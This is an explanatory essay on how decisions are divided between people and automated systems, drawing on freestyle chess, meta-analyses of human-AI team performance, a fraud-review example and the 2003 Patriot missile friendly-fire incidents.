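# The centaur's dilemma: dividing decisions between people and machines

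## The dilemma and the ways a decision can be divided

The centaur's dilemma is a problem in using artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions. A machine can often make a decision faster than a person can follow it. People may lose the advantage they wanted from the machine if they slow it down to check it, but they may lose control of what it does if they let it run. The name comes from *The Centaur's Dilemma* (2020), a book on national security law by James E. Baker, a former judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces who went on to direct a security institute at Syracuse University.

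In general use, a centaur is a person and a machine working on one decision, each doing part of it. The word comes from the creature of Greek myth that is half human and half horse. Players of freestyle chess, in which people may consult computers during a game, borrowed it for their mixed teams. The Pentagon later spoke of a "centaur model" for weapons that leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from its rules.

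Baker wrote about war and intelligence, where speed matters most. Software can track targets, plan logistics and connect data faster than any human staff, and an opponent may have similar software. Baker expects evenly matched rivals to each seek a little more speed and autonomy, and to cut corners on safety to get them. The harm from a pause therefore depends partly on what the opponent is doing, which makes the dilemma sharper for an air-defence crew than for a hospital. When a radiologist spends an extra minute on a scan, it adds to the hospital's wage bill and waiting lists, but no enemy can take advantage of the delay.

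In Baker's account, two practical questions follow. When should people rely on a machine alone, and when on people assisted by one? And how can anyone keep control of a technology that works at machine speed and sometimes produces results without a clear explanation? He thinks government needs procedures that run at machine speed when they must and at human speed "when it is wise to do so". Once events are moving at machine speed, nobody has time to work out which speed is appropriate, so somebody has to settle most of that beforehand.

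His institute later put the question in a form that is easier to apply outside the military. In *Human-Machine Teaming*, Mittelsteadt asks "with each AI application" what part the machine should drive and what part people should keep, and he expects no single answer. This is more useful than asking whether a human or a machine should decide, because it treats a decision as something with parts.

### In, on and out of the loop

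The division is usually described in terms of a loop. A person is *in the loop* when the machine cannot act until that person approves, as with a payment app that sends no money until its owner presses "confirm". A person is *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it, as a driver does with cruise control. A person is *out of the loop* when the machine acts and nobody can step in before the effect, as with an airbag. In the first two arrangements, the person can *override* the machine, which means doing something other than what it recommends or is about to do.

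*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. If the person falls asleep, everything stops with a gate, but the machine carries on with a switch.

Some writers use these terms differently. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, a study of how law handles such arrangements, count anyone involved in a single decision as "in the loop", including a supervisor who is only "on" it by the definitions above. Machine-learning engineers may also use "human in the loop" for someone whose feedback or labels help to train the model, a third usage that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists alongside those from aviation and weapons. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, liken careless use of the phrase to greenwashing because it suggests safety but leaves out what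 the human does.

Even with strict definitions, a label fits a single decision and seldom a whole system. Baum and Laux describe a car that requires its driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency before anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for the route, and out of the loop for emergency braking. If she can adjust beforehand how readily the emergency brake triggers, she has some influence over that too. Baum and Laux count this as an "anticipatory" way of being on the loop, although she is still out of the loop at the moment the car brakes.

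### Four stages

Engineers were trying to divide work between people and machines long before the current interest in AI. In 1951 a committee of the US National Research Council, preparing for a national air traffic control system, listed what people and machines each do better. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reprints the list. According to it, machines are better at speed, consistency and exact recall, and people are better at judgement and coping with variation. The list is partly out of date, since it describes machines as poor at recognising patterns, which is a large part of what people now buy AI to do.

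Later researchers devised a scale of ten levels, running from a computer that offers no help (level 1) to one that acts and ignores the human altogether (level 10). At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. Baum and Laux argue that the step from 5 to 6 matters more than the steps around it, because the gate, where the computer waits for approval, becomes a switch, where it acts unless the person stops it.

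Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, so a single level doesn't have to describe the whole decision. They also warned that automation changes the work people do and does not simply reduce it.

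A bank's fraud alert shows how a decision can be divided between people and machines. Say a customer buys a £900 camera online at three in the morning from a shop she has never used.

1. **Gathering.** Software collects the amount, the shop, the hour, the device and her past spending. No person takes part. The software does not collect the fact that she is on holiday eight time zones away, because nobody built it a way to find out.
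2. **Analysing.** A model compares the purchase with known frauds and gives it a score of 87 out of 100. Again no person takes part.
3. **Choosing.** The bank has set a rule. Below 70 the payment goes through, above 95 the software refuses it, and anything between goes to a human analyst, who releases it or blocks it. A rule like this, which sends some cases to the machine and others to a person on terms fixed beforehand, is called *routing*.
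4. **Acting.** Software holds the money, then carries out whatever the analyst picked.

At this bank, a person reviews only the cases that score between 70 and 95. The system refuses customers who score above 95 without human review, and nobody looks at cases below 70. The term "human in the loop" therefore describes only one of the three score bands.

Suppose the bank handles a million payments a day, not counting those refused automatically, and 1,000 of them are fraudulent. The software sends 5,000 payments to the analysts, including 800 of the frauds, and lets the other 995,000 through, including the remaining 200 frauds. However careful the analysts are at stage three, they will never find those 200, because the software let them through at stage two. Of the 5,000 cases the analysts do see, 4,200 are false alarms. At five minutes a case, the team needs about 52 people working eight-hour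 days. If the bank employs ten, each case gets just under a minute.

The stage at which the machine's part ends also affects how well the person does hers. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled the results of earlier experiments. With more automation, people performed better while it worked but tended to perform worse when it failed. This harm was most likely once the machine went beyond analysing information and began to pick the action. At the bank, a screen that reads "new device, unusual hour, first purchase at this shop" only analyses, while one that reads "recommended: block" picks the action. The analyst has the same title and the same power to override with either screen, but the second gives her less reason to form her own view before she clicks.

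### What the person is for

The four stages describe where a person could take part in a decision, but not why one should. Crootof and colleagues complain that officials who require a human in the loop rarely give a reason. Too often, they argue, policymakers assume that people are good at some things and machines at others, so that adding a person to a machine yields the best of both. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", from "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The assumption ignores the new errors that come from combining the two. By 2022 the US road-safety regulator had found sixteen cases in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than a second before a crash, leaving the human driver almost no time to act.

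Crootof and colleagues list nine purposes a person might serve. The most obvious is correcting errors. Michigan's unemployment agency once used software that flagged people for benefit fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, and, if no answer came, started taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% in cases a person had reviewed. The difference supports human review, although the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, and review was still a weak check because nearly half the accusations remained wrong.

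Correction can also mean adapting a sound general rule to an unusual case. A program that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that blood transfusions are available, and a doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness should adjust the estimate. A person who corrects a machine needs the power to change the result, some information the machine lacks, and enough time to use it. She also has to resist *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag.

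Coping with the unexpected takes expertise. When an autopilot fails, the pilot must immediately fly the plane without it. Cummings argues that this expertise comes from practice under uncertainty, so a pilot who has dealt with many failures is more of an expert than one who has flown the same thousands of hours uneventfully. She adds that people struggle to concentrate on a task for more than 20 to 30 minutes. Reliable automation therefore erodes the human skill needed when it fails. This loss of ability through reliance on a machine is called *deskilling*.

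Someone who has lost a job or been refused parole may want reasons, and many AI systems cannot give satisfying ones. A person whose role is to explain the result must understand how the machine reached it, or her explanation will be made up after the fact. She does not need the power to change the result, which is what a person whose role is to correct errors needs most.

Respect for the person affected is a separate matter. Some people hold that even an accurate machine judgement on an important part of someone's life treats that person as an object, and that only another human being can put this right. A milder version holds that people want a chance to tell their side and contest the outcome, and that a human is useful because she can offer it. A human who listens politely but can change nothing might satisfy the first version but would fail the second. Neither version applies to missile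 defence when the target is another missile because, as Crootof and colleagues remark, an incoming missile has no claim to a human decision.

It is fair to hold a person responsible for the final decision if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make it. If she lacks them, she may be there mainly to take the blame. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for this. The operator absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash, which protects the people who designed, bought and deployed the system.

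The last main purpose is to slow things down. A regulator who worries about high-speed share trading could require a person to approve each trade, and that person would hardly need to know anything. In this case the regulator wants human slowness, which is the whole difficulty in Baker's dilemma.

The remaining three purposes have less to do with the quality of the decision. A person may be there to show that somebody has done something about the risk, to preserve a job, or to help customers deal with the software. Professionals who want to protect their jobs have an obvious motive to say instead that they are needed to correct errors, and sometimes they are right.

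No single employee could do all this for the woman with the camera. To correct a mistake, the bank needs an analyst who can release the payment and has a few minutes to phone her. To give her reasons, it needs someone who can see what drove the score, even if that person has no authority over the payment. If she wants a hearing, she needs someone who can both see what drove the score and release the payment, and that person may not get to her case until the next day. Responsibility belongs at least partly with the manager who set the thresholds at 70 and 95, because that choice decided what happened to far more payments than any analyst will see. If the aim is to slow fraudsters down, a compulsory one-day wait on large transfers would do that without any analyst.

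## Chess teams and laboratory experiments: when two are better than one

A person and a machine working together can do better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone. In that case, including the person makes the decision less accurate, even if she is useful for some other reason. Researchers call a result *synergy* only when the pair does better than either would alone. Freestyle chess is the best-known case of synergy between people and computers, though most of that advantage later disappeared.

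### Freestyle chess

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. The next year, in León, Spain, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a match where both players could consult a PC. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but this match ended 3–3. In a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books, Kasparov explained that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

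In 2005 the German software company ChessBase hosted a "freestyle" tournament on its chess server. People could enter with any mix of teammates and computers, and several grandmasters used powerful machines. Two versions of Hydra, a supercomputer built only for chess, took part, but neither reached the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005).

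The winner, an anonymous team called ZackS, turned out to be two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with three ordinary PCs. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters in the field. Without computers, a player rated 1,000 points lower can expect roughly one point from 300 games. In the final, Cramton and Stephen beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who also had computers and a strong colleague, 2.5 to 1.5. Some people suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping them.

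The two men described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). For each move they usually picked three candidates or fewer, either from experience or because their programs agreed on them. Each man then explored different lines. When one found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the evaluations of two programs, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They had studied how each program evaluated particular kinds of position. They also watched for the "horizon effect", in which a program searches a limited number of moves ahead and misses what comes just after.

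Their third game against Dobrov shows how much of this work they did in advance. Stephen had tested the opening in hundreds of computer games, and months earlier he had found a strong pawn push for move 16 in a correspondence game. At move 23 nearly every program ranked a quiet pawn move first. The team overrode the programs and played a queen move, because it forced Dobrov to move his own queen before he could advance his centre pawns. They played the pawn move one turn later. They won the game, although one win can't show that the queen move was better. The method worked less well in very complicated positions, where they ran short of time.

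Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, strong players with computers and a worse process. "Weak" is a little misleading, because Cramton and Stephen were weak at chess by grandmaster standards but were experts on chess programs. The final matched one human-machine team against another, so it is better evidence about process than about whether people add anything to a machine. Hydra's early exit is more relevant to that question, though an entry running on Hydra won the second tournament.

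The series ran until 2008. Among the leading qualifiers for the eighth and last event, ChessBase found a "phalanx" of people using the same program, Rybka. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others thought it was getting hard to see any major advantage for a centaur over a program alone. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, a program finished first and the best human-machine team came third. Kasparov still maintained that year that a team with the right operator could beat the best machines. But a person helps a program by catching its mistakes, and a program that plays almost perfectly makes very few. The person may also introduce a new mistake each time they override the program.

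Knowing when to trust which partner may also be a different skill from playing good chess. Researchers later tested this with an artificial centaur in which one component chose between moves from two programs, Maia, which imitates human players, and Leela, which learned by playing against itself. In principle there was a lot of room for synergy, but a chess expert could identify only a small part of it, and more chess knowledge soon stopped helping. A network with no chess expertise, which learned by trial and error which partner to choose, did better than the expert. No person played in these teams, and Maia can't study an opponent's habits as Cramton and Stephen did. Still, the result fits their success, since they didn't need to play better than the programs if they could tell which program's move to choose.

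### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, looked for synergy in a much wider set of tasks. They pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report how people did alone (the *human baseline*), how the AI did alone, and how the two did together. The participants included doctors, students and online workers, and the tasks ranged from classifying images to spotting fake hotel reviews.

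To put such different tasks on one scale, they used a measure called Hedges' *g*. It takes the difference between two average scores and divides it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread, with a small correction for small samples:

*g* ≈ (pair's average − baseline average) / standard deviation

The pairs did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test where individual scores typically vary by 10 points, the average pair would score about six points above the person alone and about two points below the better partner. Vaccaro and colleagues call a gain over people alone "human augmentation". A company that measures only this gain can report a success even when the software would have done better by itself.

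The second baseline is demanding because it uses whichever partner turned out to be better, which an organisation may not know when it designs the process. When the partners perform about equally well, luck can also raise one partner's score and make the pair look worse by comparison.

The average hides a large split. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier research project, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy:

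| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore the AI. With hotel reviews, people did barely better than chance, so they had little basis for choosing between their own answer and the AI's.

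The kind of task mattered too. The pairs did worse than the better partner in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), but somewhat better in creation tasks, such as writing text or making an image (*g* = 0.19). The 34 comparisons for creation tasks were too few to rule out zero gain, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. One possible reason is that creative work has more routine parts that a person can hand to the machine than a yes-or-no decision does. In most of the experiments, both partners also made the whole decision rather than dividing it.

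Neither explanations from the AI nor information about its confidence made a detectable difference to synergy, even though researchers had put a lot of effort into both.

In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final choice, so the loss is mostly evidence about that arrangement. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task beforehand. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but with so few experiments the true effect could easily be zero or negative. Across all the experiments, results varied enormously, and researchers had picked the tasks, often ones that suited online workers with no special training, so the overall average of −0.23 is weak evidence about any particular hospital or bank.

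### Newer models and better-trained people

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the supervision of AI systems, reports that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023. Perhaps the loss was already disappearing, as one might expect with better AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text or images, using almost entirely new studies. This time AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. By 26 October 2026 they had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better partner working alone (*g* = −0.35).

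Only 171 of those comparisons, from 54 experiments, had measured the AI alone, so there is much less evidence on synergy than the headline number suggests. Excluding eight unusual experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20, close to the earlier figure. The agents could also have misread papers. People checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI rechecked the numbers in 30 papers and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The new data suggest more synergy where the person and the AI handle different parts of the task, as the three older experiments hinted. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this pattern as a lead for future experiments because other features of those studies might explain it.

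A different objection is that the experiments did not give people a fair chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, people got one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included groups who were told the outcome. Participants in the other studies could finish without finding out that the AI was bad at, say, sarcastic reviews.

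Synergy tended to be positive (*g* = 0.30) when people got both explanations and feedback on outcomes, but was negative (*g* = −0.31) when they got explanations without feedback. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and feedback helps people learn which explanations to believe. The positive figure is uncertain, with a range that includes zero, and none of the experiments deliberately gave feedback to only some people. Still, feedback could plausibly explain why Cramton and Stephen did so well, since they had spent years finding out when their programs were wrong.

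Many jobs don't provide that kind of feedback. A bank analyst who blocks a genuine payment may hear from an angry customer within the hour, but if the customer pays with another card, the analyst may never learn of the mistake.

The strongest recent evidence for synergy comes from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), which analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People first worked alone, then chatted with one of two AI models as they worked. Alone, they got 55.5% right. GPT-4o got 71% by itself, and people working with it beat that score, gaining an estimated 24 percentage points over working alone. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, got only 39% by itself but still raised people's results by 16 points.

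GPT-4o was the stronger partner, yet people working with it did better than it did alone, which goes against the 2024 pattern. People also did better with AI on questions it could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers. In a conversation, a person can supply a missing assumption or ask the model to redo a step before it gives a final answer to accept or reject.

Some people were much better at this than others, and they were not always the ones who did best alone. People whose messages took account of what information the AI had and what it still needed tended to get better replies, while solo ability did not predict reply quality. However, both models are now old. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, so conversation would have less room to improve its answers.

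### When checking the machine pays

In the usual arrangement, the machine gives an answer and a person accepts or changes it. Whether the person's review helps depends on the probability *a* that the machine is right, the share *u* of its right answers that the person changes to wrong ones, and the share *r* of its wrong answers that the person corrects.

The final answer can be right in two ways. Either the machine was right and the reviewer left its answer alone, which has probability *a*(1 − *u*), or the machine was wrong and the reviewer repaired it, which has probability (1 − *a*)*r*. The pair is therefore right with probability

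*a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

Subtracting the machine's own score, *a*, leaves (1 − *a*)*r* − *au*. The pair beats the machine only if

(1 − *a*)*r* > *au*

Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects 30% of its wrong answers. Out of 1,000 cases, the machine gets 900 right. The reviewer spoils 45 of those and corrects 30 of the 100 mistakes, which leaves 885 right answers, or 88.5%, fewer than the machine gets alone. She is six times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but there are nine times as many right answers.

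With the same reviewer and machines of different accuracy, the result changes a good deal:

| Machine alone | Right answers spoiled per 1,000 cases | Wrong answers repaired per 1,000 cases | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 120 | 69.0% |
| 80% | 40 | 60 | 82.0% |
| 90% | 45 | 30 | 88.5% |
| 99% | about 50 | 3 | about 94.4% |

At 99%, *r* must be more than 99 times *u*. Even a reviewer who caught every mistake would make things worse if she spoiled slightly over 1% of the right answers.

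For yes-or-no decisions, the condition is simply that more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be right. In the example, she overrides the machine 75 times and is right 30 times, or 40%. An organisation could check this if it recorded the machine's original answer, the final answer and the outcome. Without the machine's answer, nobody can tell whether the reviewer is helping.

In both the hotel and bird tasks, the AI was right 73% of the time, so it made 27 mistakes in every 100 cases. With the birds, the pair scored 17 points higher than the AI alone, so people must have repaired at least 63% of its mistakes, and more if they spoiled any right answers. With the hotel reviews, the pair scored four points lower than the AI alone. If people repaired 30% of the AI's mistakes there, they must have spoiled about 17% of its right answers.

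A test of a reviewer's unaided skill will overestimate how many of the machine's errors she catches. A reviewer who could answer 60% of the questions the machine gets wrong by herself will repair fewer than 60% of them after seeing its answers. Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed older experiments in which 1,621 people saw an AI's answer and explanation but could not discuss them. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who worked alone. Seeing a wrong answer first made them less likely to find the right one, an automation bias that lowers *r*.

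A reviewer can also stop checking and accept everything. Then *u* and *r* are both zero, and the pair scores the same as the machine alone but costs an extra salary. Improving the machine may also change *r*. Better software may fix the obvious mistakes first, and the remaining ones may be harder for a person to spot.

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they often aren't. In the example, the reviewer repairs 30 answers and spoils 45, so she is still worth having if each mistake she repairs would have done more than one and a half times as much harm as each one she introduces. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about radiology and bail decisions, where a person who prevents a few very harmful errors might justify some loss of average accuracy. But the person has to catch those particular errors, and an average score won't show whether that happens.

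### Pooling and routing

One alternative is to ask for the person's judgement before she sees the machine's, then combine the two by a fixed rule. Berger and colleagues say it is well documented that judgements combined this way can be better than either the person's or the machine's alone. The method works when the person and the machine make different mistakes, as the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports for doctors and AI models.

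A person can improve an algorithm's results even when the algorithm is the stronger partner. In *Effective Generative AI*, Saghafian and Idan (2024) describe work with the Mayo Clinic on reducing hospital readmissions after transplants. The algorithm did much better than the best human expert, but combining it with the experts' intuition did better still. Saghafian ran the project himself and argues for centaurs generally, so it isn't neutral evidence. It does show that experts may know something an algorithm can use, even if they would be poor judges of when to override it.

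Routing, which the bank in the earlier example used for its fraud alerts, divides the cases instead. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, 800 of them easy and 200 hard. These figures are invented too:

| Cases | Machine right | Person right |
|---|---|---|
| 800 easy | 776 (97%) | 680 (85%) |
| 200 hard | 124 (62%) | 150 (75%) |
| All 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 830 (83%) |

If the machine decides the easy cases and the person decides the hard ones, they get 776 + 150 = 926 right, or 92.6%. That is better than either would do alone, even though the person is worse overall and neither has learned anything from the other. She also handles only 200 cases instead of checking 1,000, so she can spend five times as long on each. The drawback is that nobody checks the machine's 24 mistakes on easy cases. If she reviewed every case, she might catch some of them, but she might also change some of the machine's 776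 right answers to wrong ones.

This depends on identifying the hard cases before anyone knows the right answers. In the example, sending a hard case to the person raises accuracy by 13 percentage points, while sending an easy one lowers it by 12. Routing therefore does worse than the machine alone unless at least 48% of the cases she receives are hard. If the rule picked 200 cases at random, only about 40 would be hard, and the combined score would fall to 88.6%.

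Sending a person the cases in which the machine has low confidence works if those are the cases it tends to get wrong. But a machine can easily be wrong with high confidence when it meets a new type of fraud or a patient unlike those in its training data. The bank missed its 200 frauds this way. A better score might have caught them, and so might human review of a random sample of low-scoring payments.

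A case that is hard for the machine may also be hard for people. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) draws on earlier research by Dai and Singh on when to use AI in a patient's care. For low-risk patients, AI worked best as a gatekeeper that decides who needs to see a specialist. For high-risk patients, it worked better as a second opinion after the specialist. For some patients in between, where uncertainty was greatest, it was best not to use AI. Afroogh and colleagues build on this to offer a general guide that gives people more control as the risk rises. But a label such as "high risk" describes the harm a mistake would do, not whether the person or the machine is less likely to make one. In the routing example, sending the hard cases to the person helps because she gets 75% of them right. If she got only 60% right, the combined score would be 89.6%,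 and leaving everything to the machine would be slightly more accurate.

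## Patriot missile defence in 2003: a person supervising a machine too fast to check

In missile defence, a person supervising the machine has very little time to find out anything it has missed. A missile travelling at 1,500 metres per second covers 90 kilometres in a minute, and within that minute the defenders must detect it, identify it, decide to fire and get an interceptor into its path. The US Army's Patriot system, a radar and a set of missile launchers run from a small control station, can do all of this with almost no human help. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it was very successful against Iraqi missiles, but it also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

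### Automatic and semi-automatic

Patriot's radar finds and tracks an object. Software then uses the object's flight path and other features to classify it, for instance as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The system also sends a radio query known as IFF (identification friend or foe), which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The software ranks the threats by urgency, and two operators see the results as icons on a digital map.

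The mode determines what the operators can do next. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains how the modes differ. He is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years.

| Stage | Patriot | Crew in semi-automatic mode | Crew in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Finds and tracks objects, sends the IFF query | Can ask other units what they see | Same, if there is time |
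| Analysing | Classifies and ranks them | Can question the classification | Same, if there is time |
| Choosing | Selects a target | Must authorise the shot, or Patriot will not fire | Must stop the shot, or Patriot will fire |
| Acting | Launches and guides the interceptor | Can abort it in flight | Same |

The crew is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. Hawley complains that automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence what the software does.

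An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that Patriot's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, Safeguard's users would have accepted a great deal of risk. Patriot works lower down, in a more cluttered sky, where Hawley thinks misidentification is much more likely. Army guidance at first told crews not to use automatic mode. In 1991, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles because those engagements were too fast and complex to run by hand, and the Army came out of the war confident in that mode. Hawley wrote a paper the next year warning of trouble, and after the 2003 shootdowns one of the investigators told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

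### Three incidents

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen that indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The identification friend or foe (IFF) query got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado and instantly killed its crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

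The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found many causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably through a loss of power that the cockpit did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded it into this battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring unit. They had almost nothing to check the symbol against except the missing IFF reply, which seemed to confirm that it was a missile.

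On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi one and fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar. Nobody was hurt. According to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), a less reliable source than the official inquiries, the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the system on automatic. If so, nobody was supervising it. It is not clear how the software had classified the F-16 or how many seconds its pilot had. Other pilots had already learned to fear Patriot. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes a history of the air war that describes crews taking evasive action and making "frantic calls" to get Patriot radars to break their lock.

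After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before anything fired. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made them ready.

On 2 April, near Karbala, a battery reported an incoming missile to its command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery reported a missile too and judged that it was the target. Each report made the other operators more confident, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), although there was no missile. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars close together could create false "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. Because the second battery used the same kind of radar and software, its report was much weaker confirmation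 than it seemed.

The officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says that the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, it fired. The interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist and found a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who became the third airman to die. His father later said that White saw two launches and had less than ten seconds to escape (*Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, republished by NBC News Clone).

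The Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The official summary, as quoted in the NBC story, says that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which fits Hawley's version better. In his version, the commanders had added a human decision but put it on a control that also worked as the trigger.

### Did the crews trust Patriot too much?

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Army had trained operators to trust the software and run it largely automatically. That would make sense in a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition flights. With 60 Patriot units in the area, the board estimated that there could have been millions of sightings of friendly aircraft. If there were two million, and the software made a dangerous mistake once in a million,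 it would produce two false targets, compared with nine real ones.

The British inquiry also found that crews had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had practised more on general threats than on false alarms. Hawley adds that the Army reduced crews' training and experience after 1991.

Better training might have saved the Tornado. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but waiting would have meant risking their own lives. A more sceptical crew seems less likely to have saved White, because commanders had already become more sceptical and the extra check failed. The F-16 incident has little to do with trust, unless trust is why the crew left the system on automatic. Ding argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule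 the software's identifications, and puts more of the blame on how the Army and its contractor developed the software.

A veto is useful only if the crew has information to base it on. Patriot fired at nine missiles and two friendly aircraft. If the crews had been unable to tell them apart and had vetoed half of the launches at random, they would on average have saved one aircraft and let four or five missiles through. By the review condition in the previous section, that would be worthwhile only if an aircraft is worth several times as much as what each missile would have hit.

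Air-defence systems like Patriot had long been subject to a requirement for "positive human control", similar in aim to today's Directive 3000.09. Hawley says developers and users would claim to meet it with little more than "a warm body" at the console. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers an automated system with a badly trained crew to be fully automatic in practice, and he is no longer sure what training would be good enough.

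### The cost of not firing

Slowing Patriot down would still be unsafe. In February 1991 a Scud hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers, more than a third of the US service members killed in the Gulf War. Patriot failed to stop the missile because its computer had been running for so long that a timing error had built up in the software. Engineers had already written a fix, Ding says, but hadn't treated it as urgent because they didn't expect crews to go so long without a restart. Dhahran is good evidence of the harm a missed missile can do, but not that automation is reliable, since the software failed.

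In 2003 Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas under its protection, and none caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable one. The Army's claims after the 1991 war gave reason to doubt such a record. It first claimed 45 interceptions out of 47 and later reduced this to 24, while a congressional study found good evidence for four at most, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The board had better evidence in 2003, because enough other sensors had observed the eight successes. Critics pointed out that Iraq's newer missiles were easier to hit than Scuds. Even so, it is hard to argue that the coalition would have been safer without Patriot.

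The Air Force came close to testing this. After White's death, it took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. Crews often have no time to ask, so Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

Hawley still favours a high level of automation against a large salvo. If ten missiles arrive within a minute, a person who must approve each shot has six seconds per missile. He objects to using the same mode when many friendly aircraft are flying and missiles are rare.

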